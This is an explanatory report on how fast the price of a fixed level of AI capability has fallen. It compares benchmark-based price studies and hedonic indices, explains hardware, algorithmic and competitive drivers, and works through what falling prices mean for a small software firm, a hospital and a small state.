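# The falling cost of a fixed level of AI capability, and whether small actors can catch up

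## Background: how AI capability is measured, sold and owned

The cost of a fixed level of AI capability is what a buyer pays, at a given date, for a set level of performance from an AI model, such as a certain score on a test or a usable summary of a ten-page contract. That cost falls fast. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the lowest price for a model in the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of early 2023, fell roughly 60-fold in 45 months. Meanwhile, models that anyone can download have trailed the leading companies' products by some months, and those products have kept improving. A person or organisation with little money is therefore much better equipped than a few years ago but still behind. People who think about AI policy disagree over whether the improvement or the remaining gap matters more.

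### Training, inference and the price of a token

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text it produces in response to its input. Training sets these numbers. The developer's computers have the model predict huge quantities of text, and later attempt tasks with checkable answers, adjusting the weights slightly after each attempt towards values that would have done better. Training takes place before the model has any customers, and at the leading companies it is extremely expensive. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Each answer costs little, but the cost recurs with every use.

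Companies sell inference by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They quote prices in dollars per million tokens, usually with one price for the text the customer sends and a higher one for the text the model writes. A "blended" price averages the two, weighted by an assumed ratio of input to output.

Suppose a model costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens (invented prices). A doctor sends it 6,000 words of notes, or 8,000 tokens, and gets back a letter of 600 words, or 800 tokens. The input costs 0.8 cents and the output 0.4 cents, so the letter costs 1.2 cents. Many recent models also write out long working before they answer, which the customer pays for at the output price. If the working runs to 10,000 tokens, the letter costs 6.2 cents. The price per task, which is what the doctor's employer cares about, has risen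 about fivefold with no change in the price per token.

### Who holds the weights

A trained model is a file, and its developer decides who gets it. The developer of a closed model does not release the file. Customers send their text to servers run by the developer or a partner and receive the answer. The developer can raise the price, change the model, retire it or turn a customer away. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and train them further. Many users instead rent open-weight models by the token from a hosting company, much as they would a closed model, except that several hosts can offer the same model and compete on price.

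Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", although most offer less than the term implies. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a separate definition for AI. It requires that people be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make this possible, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

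Almost no developers meet that last requirement. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none came with the required account of the data. Mozilla also describes a fuller release from a Swiss public consortium, which trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code. The definition does not require the raw data, some of which a developer may have no right to share. In the questions and answers that accompany *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative rejects the common idea that training data are to a model what source code is to a program.

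The missing recipe may hardly matter to someone who only wants to use a model, because the downloaded file runs just as well without it. Someone who has only the weights can also adapt the model indefinitely, but they need the recipe to know what went into it or to build the next version without the original developer. The licence can also restrict what they may lawfully do with the model, although in practice nobody can take the file back.

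### Benchmarks, and an index made of many

Comparing prices at a fixed capability requires a way to tell whether two models are equally capable. The basic tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. For example, GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, and FrontierMath includes problems up to research level. In data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME in March 2023. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME at its higher effort setting and 27% on FrontierMath.

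Each test can therefore distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. GSM8K can no longer separate good models from better ones, and weak models all scored zero on FrontierMath, even when some were better than others. Epoch estimates that benchmarks typically saturate within one to three years, which makes it hard to use one to track a price for longer than that.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this by combining many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's overview) into one scale. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different tests. If some models have taken both test A and test B, their results show how much harder B is, so a model that took only B can be placed on the same scale as one that took only A. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, estimates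 every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. Google DeepMind, whose own models appear in the ranking, funded the paper, but Epoch owns and runs the index independently.

The formula, as Epoch AI gives it, is short. Write C for a model's capability, D for a benchmark's difficulty and a for the benchmark's slope. Then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises around that point, so the same gain in capability can raise scores by different amounts on different benchmarks. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same ten points should take it from 25% to 72%.

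Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful, because Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For comparison, the highest score among reasoning models (which write out their working) has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The index has weaknesses that matter for small actors. Developers can tune a model to score well on well-known benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail the leaders. The index can also rate a specialised model far too low. Mozilla mentions East African farmers who diagnose sick cassava plants with a model small enough to fit on a phone, and how well that model does at competition mathematics doesn't matter to them.

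### The task horizon

A second measure compares models with human working time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for risky degrees of autonomy, hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete more than a hundred tasks. For most of the tasks, it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on each task several times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as described in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The model's task horizon is the human time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

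GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster when they finish at all. The people in the comparison are like new hires or freelancers, with no background knowledge of the project. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and models do worse on messy ones.

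Horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The uncertainty range was 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had too few long tasks left for a precise estimate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were improving fast at the skills AI research requires, and that those skills were getting harder to measure.

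### Three small actors

Here, a small actor is a person, firm, public body or small state that cannot afford to train a leading model or run inference on a very large scale. Three invented cases cover most kinds of small actor.

The two-person software firm builds booking systems for small hotels. It rents models by the token, can switch supplier in an afternoon, and competes with firms that have far more staff and money.

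The regional hospital wants software to draft discharge letters and summarise patients' notes, and would prefer to keep the notes in the building. Its staff must test any model before doctors rely on it, so a supplier that changes the model every few months makes them repeat the tests. Discharge letters probably have a good-enough threshold, a level of capability above which further improvement adds little because doctors already sign nearly every draft unchanged.

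The small state has about a million inhabitants, a language that few foreigners speak, and enough money for a modest computing centre. Its officials worry that a foreign company or government might cut off a service the ministries depend on. They also have to negotiate with much richer states and defend their networks against them.

### Four meanings of "catching up"

When somebody claims that small actors are catching up, they may mean any of four things.

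They may mean being able to afford a fixed capability, so that a job that was too expensive last year now fits the budget. The software firm can do this as easily with a closed model as with an open one, and it does not need to know who leads the field.

Catching up may mean reaching the leader's present level later. The lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at four months in May 2026, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in that field.

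They may mean holding a copy that nobody can withdraw, which is what the small state's officials want most. A downloaded model provides this if the holder can also find machines to run it on, but a closed model does not, however cheap it is.

They may instead mean matching the leader on the same day. The capability gap measures this as the difference in performance between leader and follower on one date. The leader here is the frontier, the most capable publicly available model, so models that companies keep in-house are not counted.

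Epoch's scores for 2026 show how these come apart. Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3 are open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Date | Frontier model | ECI | Best open-weight model | ECI | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 8.0 |
| 16 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 |

In July, the software firm can use Kimi K3 to get slightly more capability than anyone could buy in February, a little over five months earlier. The price is low compared with that of the leading models. On a different index, Mozilla found the best open-weight model two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30% of its list price. The firm can also keep a copy of the weights, even if it has to rent the hardware. But a competitor that pays for Claude Fable 5 in July is five points ahead, though the estimates are uncertain by two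 or three points either way and the ranges for the two models just overlap. The leading models also kept improving. By October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, with two other models above it.

Two rival claims bear on whether the firm should mind those five points. The first is that "good enough" AI empowers people and organisations with little money, because cheap models can already do most of what they need, or soon will. The second is that only their position relative to the leaders matters, because a capability's value to its owner depends on what everyone else can do at the same time.

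## How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

Researchers agree that the price of a fixed capability has been falling, but their estimates of the rate range from about 40% a year to 900-fold a year, mostly because they measure different things. Some use the price per million tokens, while others use the price per finished answer. Some track only the cheapest model that reaches the required level, while others average over all models on sale. The studies also cover different years, and a level of performance gets cheaper much faster just after a model first reaches it than later.

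### Defining the price

A model's score on a test depends on how much the buyer lets it spend. With a bigger budget it can write out more working or make several attempts, and its score usually rises until extra spending stops helping. METR (2026) therefore defines the cost of a fixed score as the smallest expenditure at which the model reaches it. If s(x) is the score at an expenditure of x dollars and T is the target score, then

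cost of T = the smallest x for which s(x) ≥ T

The market price of a capability on a given date is the lowest cost of reaching the target with any model on sale that day. This excludes models that cannot reach the target on any budget. The annual fall in price is the price on that date divided by the price a year later.

The cost of the newest models is a different quantity from the price of a fixed capability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that plotting the cost of each leading model, as researchers sometimes do, cannot show how cheap an older level of capability has become, because every model on the plot was state of the art at release.

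Authors also report the fall in different units. A fall of 0.51 a year "in logs" means that the price is multiplied by e^(−0.51), or about 0.60, each year, which is a fall of 40%. A fall of 47% a quarter leaves 53% of the price after three months and about 8% after twelve, so the price drops roughly 13-fold in a year. Small differences in the rate add up quickly, as they do with compound interest. Take a task that costs $100 today:

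| Annual fall | Price left after one year | Price left after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $60 | $36 |
| 5-fold | $20 | $4 |
| 10-fold | $10 | $1 |
| 13-fold | $7.69 | $0.59 |

A price that falls 40% a year takes five years to drop as far as a price that falls 13-fold does in one. If the price fell 900-fold a year, a task that costs $100 today would cost about a hundredth of a cent after two years, so it is worth checking how the 900-fold estimate was made.

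### The cheapest model above a threshold

The simplest way to measure the fall is to pick a benchmark score and track the lowest token price among the models that reach it. According to Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Guido Appenzeller of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz put the fall at about tenfold a year in 2024. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), by Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, tracked prices at many scores on six benchmarks and found falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* dates the price falls to between April 2023 and March 2025, so both estimates describe an earlier market, in which most models answered without first writing out long reasoning.

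One of the benchmarks was GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. GPT-4 scored 33% on it, not far above the 25% that guessing would earn. These models successively lowered the price of doing at least as well:

| Date | Model | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 6.00 |
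| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 0.12 |

Cottier and colleagues fitted a steady exponential decline to these prices and got a rate of 40-fold a year. Using only the first and last prices gives about 27-fold a year. The fitted rate is higher because the fitted line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. The actual decline was uneven, with nearly all of it in the first fourteen months and hardly any in the next seven.

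The 900-fold figure is for a higher score on the same exam, the 53% that GPT-4o reached in May 2024. GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens. In December, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, matched that score for $0.12 per million. The price therefore fell about 60-fold in seven months. The 900-fold figure comes from extending a trend fitted to four models to a full year.

Phi 4 is also the last model in the slowest series, which tracks the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a set of short programming problems. That price fell from $3.25 in June 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, or about 9-fold a year. The fastest series, for GPT-4o's score, ends with the same model on the same day, but its rate is much higher because it started from a higher price and covers seven months rather than eighteen. Cottier and colleagues warned at the time that the steepest falls were the most recent and might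 not last.

Another weakness of the method is that it compares prices per token, so it misses the cost of the long reasoning that reasoning models write out. This hardly mattered in 2023, but *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that this reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of running such models on benchmarks.

### The cost of running a whole benchmark

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with this by calculating what it cost to run each model on a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens the model used, including its working, by the lowest token price any provider charged at the time. The token counts came from Epoch AI. The prices, from April 2024 to November 2025, came from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and lists their prices. Besides GPQA Diamond, they used OTIS Mock AIME, which tests competition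 mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering.

They then fitted this equation to each benchmark separately:

log(Price_it) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(Performance_i) + β₂ · t + ε_it

Price_it is the cost of running model i through the benchmark at the prices of date t. Performance_i is the share of the benchmark that the model gets right, and logit(Y) = ln(Y / (1 − Y)). (The paper's printed equation has a plain logarithm there, but its text describes a logit.) The logit gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₁ measures how much more expensive a higher score is, and β₀ sets the starting level. The error term ε_it covers everything else, such as an unusually wordy model or an unusually cheap provider.

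The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the log of the price when the score stays the same, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. For GPQA Diamond, β₂ is about −1.67, which means the price falls 5.3-fold each year.

Gundlach and colleagues ran the main version only on what one might call best-value models. They dropped any model if an earlier one had both a better score and a lower cost, on the grounds that a sensible customer would not choose it. They also ran it on the open-weight models alone, and on every model in the data:

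| Benchmark | Best-value models (90% interval) | Best-value open-weight models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold | 3.8-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | too few models | 1.6-fold |

They summarize the first column as a five- to tenfold fall per year. The intervals are wide. The one for SWE-bench Verified, the closest of the three to paid work, is of little use to a buyer because it is based on 13 data points and runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall.

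Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are mostly lower than Cottier's. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Their data begin a year later, so they leave out the period when the market was very young. They also have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, so a single unusually cheap model like Phi 4 has less influence on the result.

They also grouped models by their score on GPQA Diamond and measured the fall in price within each group. The price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year and the price of the lowest 1.7-fold. An average fall of five- or tenfold a year is therefore a poor guide both for a buyer who wants last year's best performance and for one who has been doing a simple job with a simple model all along. The price of the simple job had little room to fall because it was already low. In Cottier's data, matching GPT-4's science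 score cost 13 cents per million tokens by May 2024.

### The cheapest route to an answer

Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, come closest to METR's definition. They estimated the lowest cost per question of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Zhu describes their method as choosing the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget for each score. If a buyer could reach the required score for less money by setting a strong model to reason less, that also counts as a price fall.

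On this measure, the price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) add that rougher evidence suggests a similar pace back to November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 fully available. The price fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games.

How fast the price falls depends heavily on how long a level has been available. According to Roodman and Bye, the price falls 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it is falling 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra for it. This slowdown also helps explain the older results. Cottier's steepest rate and Gundlach's 31-fold rate are for scores that models had only recently reached, while the slow rates are for scores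 reached earlier.

*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) highlights the most striking case in the report. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall in under 18 months. That is more than 80-fold a year, so the case is a much better example of the pace for a new level of performance than of the average, which is 13-fold a year.

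Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market, and ask readers not to treat the numbers as exact. A commenter on their post pointed out that a benchmark question ends when the model answers, while real work also involves retries, checks and a person who signs off on the result. The commenter expected the total price of that work to fall much more slowly.

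In the earlier example, the regional hospital's discharge letter cost 6.2 cents, with long working included. If a doctor whose time costs $90 an hour takes two minutes to check each letter, the check adds $3. A 13-fold fall in the model's price then cuts the full cost of a letter from about $3.06 to just over $3.00, a saving of 2%. To save much more than that, the hospital needs a more capable model whose letters take less time to check.

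### An index of every posted price

Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, built a price index for the whole market instead of tracking the price of the cheapest adequate model. The study links 21,024 posted token prices from 86 providers to a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. The main results cover January 2025 to July 2026.

Suppose a company sells model A for $10 per million tokens. In June it launches model B, which is much more capable, at the same price, and leaves A's price unchanged. A matched-model index, which tracks each model's own price from month to month, shows no change, even though $10 now buys more capability than it did in May. A hedonic index accounts for this by estimating how price varies with capability among the models on sale, then calculating how the price of a constant capability has changed. The choice matters for official figures because the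 US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models, without a hedonic adjustment, to price software in its consumer price index.

Zhu's hedonic equation resembles Gundlach's:

log(p_et) = α + β · θ_e + δ_t + ε_et

Here p_et is the posted price per token of listing e in month t, where a listing is one model on one provider's service. θ_e is the model's capability, estimated from many benchmarks in much the same way as the Epoch Capabilities Index. β is the price premium for greater capability, α is a constant, and ε_et is the error. Each month has its own term δ_t, the general level of prices at equal capability, so prices don't have to follow one straight trend. The price index follows δ_t.

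The two approaches gave very different answers. Individual models' own prices fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or 7%, while prices at constant capability fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%). The second figure is the sum of two changes. The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, but their average capability also rose, which at the going premium for capability was worth a price cut of 0.58 a year in logs. Buyers therefore gained almost entirely from new models that offered more for similar money, rather than from price cuts on old ones.

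The index fell in jumps. Half of the total change came in February and September 2025, mostly because of new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the small GPT-5 nano. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, though seven months is a short period and the interval is consistent with a modest rise or fall.

A fall of 40% a year is much smaller than a 13-fold fall, partly because the index gives every listing equal weight, including models that few people still have reason to choose. Zhu could test the effect of equal weighting only on 56 models with usage data from one marketplace in 2025. Prices in that group fell about 7-fold over the year with equal weights, and about 21-fold when weighted by the number of tokens customers bought. The group is small and prices fell unusually fast that year, so the 21-fold figure is not an estimate for the whole market, but the difference suggests that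 customers moved towards better-value models.

Equal weighting cannot be the whole explanation. Zhu also followed the cheapest model above a fixed capability, much as Cottier and colleagues had done. The lowest token price fell by 37% a year for models above the median capability of January 2025, and by 57% a year for those above the top quartile. Both rates are far slower than any in Cottier's study. Cheap models may already have met these standards at the start, leaving little room for prices to fall. A price per token also leaves out any saving from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu's figures do not show how much each of these contributes.

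### What happens when suspect benchmarks are removed

Zhu's result also depends on the distances between models on the capability scale, which contamination can distort. If a benchmark's questions and answers end up in a model's training data, the model scores higher on that benchmark than its real ability warrants.

Zhu's scale links old models to new ones mainly through ten benchmarks. The planned test for contamination was to compare models released before and after each benchmark's publication, but seven of the ten benchmarks are older than nearly every model in the data, which left too few earlier models for a comparison. Zhu instead tested whether each benchmark behaves the same way for models from different years once their overall capability is taken into account. Of the nine benchmarks that could be tested this way, six behaved differently across years. Contamination would produce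 this pattern, but other differences between models from different years could too.

Zhu then rebuilt the scale without those six benchmarks. The order of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scales, but the price index fell much more slowly. With the six benchmarks included, it fell by 0.51, 0.75 or 0.89 a year in logs, depending on how Zhu allowed for uncertainty in the capability estimates. Without them, it fell by 0.34, 0.35 or 0.38, roughly 30% a year in each case, and two of the three intervals included no fall at all.

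The average gain in capability was almost the same on both scales, but β, the premium for a more capable model, dropped by about half when Zhu took the capability estimates at face value. The index uses that premium to value each gain in capability, so the same progress then counted as a much smaller price cut. Zhu concludes that two scales can rank models almost identically and still give different estimates of how fast prices are falling.

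Excluding the suspect models tests how sensitive the index is, but it does not prove that the lower rate is right, because the list of suspect models comes from Zhu's own audit. The same problem can affect threshold studies in general. A cheap new model that was trained on the test questions can reach the threshold without matching the older model it seems to replace, and the measured price fall is then too large.

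### Why the thirteenfold estimate still stands

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but the data do not establish a fall at constant quality. Two of the three versions of the index rise, by 0.31 and 0.79 a year in logs, and the third falls by 0.48, but every interval includes zero. This result does not necessarily contradict Emberson and Roodman, whose 13-fold fall is also a price per task.

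The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. If they measured the same thing, Zhu's intervals would be too narrow to reconcile the results. A 13-fold fall in a year is a fall of 92%, and the highest upper bound of Zhu's intervals is 77%.

Zhu multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it needed for a fixed set of tests. Artificial Analysis had counted those tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to use the same count for every earlier month. Two thirds of the observations therefore combine an earlier month's price with a token count from the summer of 2026, and the index can't show whether a model came to need fewer tokens over its life.

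The coverage differs even more. Emberson and Roodman's data contain 87 models that were the cheapest way to reach some score between April 2025 and July 2026, and Zhu's per-task data include 14 of them. If one new model in a market of a hundred does the job for a tenth of the previous lowest price and the rest keep their prices, the average price hardly changes, but a customer who switches from the previous cheapest model saves 90%. An index that leaves out most of the new models cannot show whether that happened. Zhu says the per-task series cannot test the 13-fold figure, and the November 2026 revision of the paper withdraws the per-task result reported in the first version.

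The 13-fold estimate therefore still holds for the cheapest available way to answer benchmark questions. Nobody has yet produced a comparable figure for the average task that customers pay for. Zhu notes that this would require recording token use month by month as it happens.

### Which rate a small buyer faces

How fast the price falls depends first on whether the buyer can change models. For a buyer who stays with the same model, the price falls about 7% a year (the matched-model rate), so a job that costs $100 now will still cost about $87 after two years. Buyers who switch models save more.

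The two-person software firm can switch models in an afternoon. If it has just built a feature that only this year's best models can handle, it can reasonably expect the cost of that feature to fall 13-fold or more in the first year. For something models have done well for a couple of years, fivefold a year is a better planning figure, close to Roodman and Bye's rate for levels of that age and near the bottom of Gundlach and colleagues' main range. For the simplest jobs that is probably too hopeful, since the price of reaching the lowest scores in Gundlach and colleagues' data fell only 1.7-fold a year. The firm should not budget for a steady monthly decline, because the savings come when somebody releases a model that does the same job for less, and in some half-years nobody does.

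The hospital has to repeat its tests whenever it changes models. Suppose it produces 40,000 discharge letters a year at 6.2 cents each, or about $2,500 in total. A model that did the same work for a fifth of the price would save about $2,000 a year. If the tests take two weeks of a doctor's time at $90 an hour, they cost $7,200, which would take more than three years to earn back. The hospital may therefore sensibly ignore a fivefold price fall until it has another reason to switch. The price fall mattered most to a buyer like this when it first made the letters affordable.

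The small state may accept only models whose weights it can keep. The price of the best-value open-weight models fell about 4.6- or 4.7-fold a year at a constant score. That is nearly as fast as the whole market on science questions, but less than half as fast on competition mathematics. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models offered much of the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models mostly had the top scores. The companies that sell closed models also compete for the cheaper work. Tabarrok thinks open-weight models threaten these companies less than people suppose, because their own products keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance. The cheapest model good enough for a ministry will therefore sometimes be one the state cannot download, and the state will have to pay more if it wants a copy that nobody can withdraw.

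## Why the price falls, and why total bills can still rise

The price of an answer from an AI model is the product of three quantities:

price per answer = cost per unit of computation × computation per answer × (price ÷ cost)

Better chips lower the cost of each computation. Better models and software reduce the amount of computation needed for a given level of capability, which researchers call a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Competition forces companies to accept smaller margins, but margins can't shrink for long, because a company that sells below cost needs investors to cover the loss. The price can therefore keep falling for longer if more of the fall comes from better chips, models and software.

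### Separating hardware, efficiency and competition

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate the effects of hardware, algorithms and competition. Any company can host an open-weight model, so a host that charges much more than its costs should lose customers to another host offering the same model. If competition keeps margins thin over the whole period, a fall in price must reflect a fall in costs. They divided the open-weight price fall by the improvement in hardware and attributed the rest, about threefold a year, to algorithms. Prices fell faster when they included closed models, and they attributed part of the difference to competition.

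| Benchmark | Total annual fall | Hardware | Algorithms | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.3-fold | 2.5-fold |

The last three columns multiply to give the total, apart from rounding. The hardware figure assumes that the cost of a given performance falls 30% a year, which divides the cost by 1.43. But the Epoch AI estimate behind it is that performance per dollar rises about 30% a year, which would divide the cost by 1.3. Algorithms would then account for about a 3.5-fold reduction.

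The remainder might come entirely from efficiencies that the companies selling closed models found but did not publish, rather than from competition. Gundlach and colleagues do have one piece of evidence for competition. Among models scoring 40–60% on GPQA Diamond, closed models suddenly became much cheaper while open-weight ones did not.

The assumption of thin margins is also doubtful. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights and sells access to them, announced a large price rise in August 2026. The Hong Kong news agency report *DeepSeek計劃大幅上調API服務定價* (HKCNA, 2026) cited analysts who expected the industry to move away from subsidised low prices. If developers were subsidising open-weight models in 2025, some of the apparent efficiency gain came from discounted prices. Gundlach and colleagues removed free offers from their data but used the lowest price from any provider,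 so deep discounts would have remained in the data.

Hosts can also cut costs by keeping their machines busy. To produce a token, a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) has to read the model's weights from memory, and much of that reading can be shared among customers served at the same time. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) cites a study in which a million output tokens cost between $0.21 and $15.25 on identical chips, depending on how heavily customers used them. A host that attracts more customers can therefore lower its price without any new algorithm.

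The choice of models matters even more. The threefold figure comes from best-value models alone. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the interval includes a price increase. After the hardware adjustment, no clear gain remains. On OTIS Mock AIME, the adjusted gain is 1.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many developers aim for speed or for abilities these tests do not cover. The best-value rate is the right one for a buyer who can choose any model, but it probably overstates progress in the typical model.

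*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that the threefold figure rests on a few open models over a short period. For its model of AI research, the paper pools that figure with three estimates of training efficiency and gets about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5- to 7.5-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also compare their figure with a study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency on constant hardware. But that gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, so it amounts to about 1.8-fold a year and gives their annual rate little support.

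### Why new capabilities get cheaper fastest

The first model to reach a new level of capability is often expensive, because its developer wanted a high score and could get it by making the model bigger or letting it reason for longer. Developers then look for cheaper ways to get the same result.

One way to lower the price of a given level of capability is to train a smaller model on more data. The computation needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses, so a model half the size costs about half as much to run. The smaller model needs more training data to perform as well, but the developer pays for training once and saves on every answer. Training the smaller model on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, can also help.

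Another way to reduce computation is to use only some of the model's parameters for each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many specialised blocks and sends each token through a few of them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, has 744 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, according to Matsuoka. Each token therefore takes about 5% of the computation it would if the model used all its parameters, although the machine still has to hold the whole model in memory.

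Developers can also train a model to reach the same answer with less working. In the earlier example, the hospital's discharge letter cost 6.2 cents, including 5 cents for 10,000 tokens of working. If a new model needs only 2,000 tokens, the letter costs 2.2 cents at the same price per token.

These savings multiply together, and there is most room for them when a level of capability is new. Once a small model can do a job with little reasoning, fewer savings remain. Gundlach and colleagues put the price decline for the lowest scores at 1.7-fold a year, not far above the 1.4-fold they attribute to hardware alone.

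The extra charge for a better model has shrunk as well. In the earliest thirteen months of Zhu's data, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much per token. In the latest thirteen months, which end in July 2026, it cost about 1.9 times as much. (Both figures take the capability estimates at face value.)

In one extreme case, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, then GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September at $10. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, judged the two models comparable, partly from personal use. The prices alone do not show whether OpenAI found a cheaper way to serve that level of performance, accepted a smaller margin, or both.

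### When the bill goes up

A bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose the two-person software firm uses 100 million tokens a month at $10 per million and pays $1,000. A year later the price has fallen tenfold, to $1 per million, but the firm uses twenty times as many tokens, or 2 billion, so its monthly bill doubles to $2,000.

A twentyfold rise is easy to reach if the firm starts using agents, which work through a task in many steps. At each step, the model rereads the whole record of the work so far. If each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the final record is 50,000 tokens long, but the model has reread about 1.2 million tokens in total. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the rereading.

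Providers reduce this cost by storing text the model has already processed (caching) and charging less to read it again. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs $10 per million ordinary input tokens and $1 per million cached ones, so the rereading in this example costs about $1.23 instead of $12.25. Anthropic cut the cached price to $0.25 with Fable 5.1 in September 2026, which lowers the rereading cost to 31 cents. Woolf estimates that this change cut the cost of running coding agents on the model by 70–75%.

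The cost of running benchmarks has followed the same pattern as the firm's bill. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running a model through GPQA Diamond rose even as the price of any given score fell several-fold a year. The average for SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly flat, but running some models through it cost thousands of dollars. The newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Developers who follow the usual rules for efficient training increase a model's size with the square root of the training computation. A hundredfold increase in training computation therefore produces a model about ten times as large, which needs about ten times as much computation per token.

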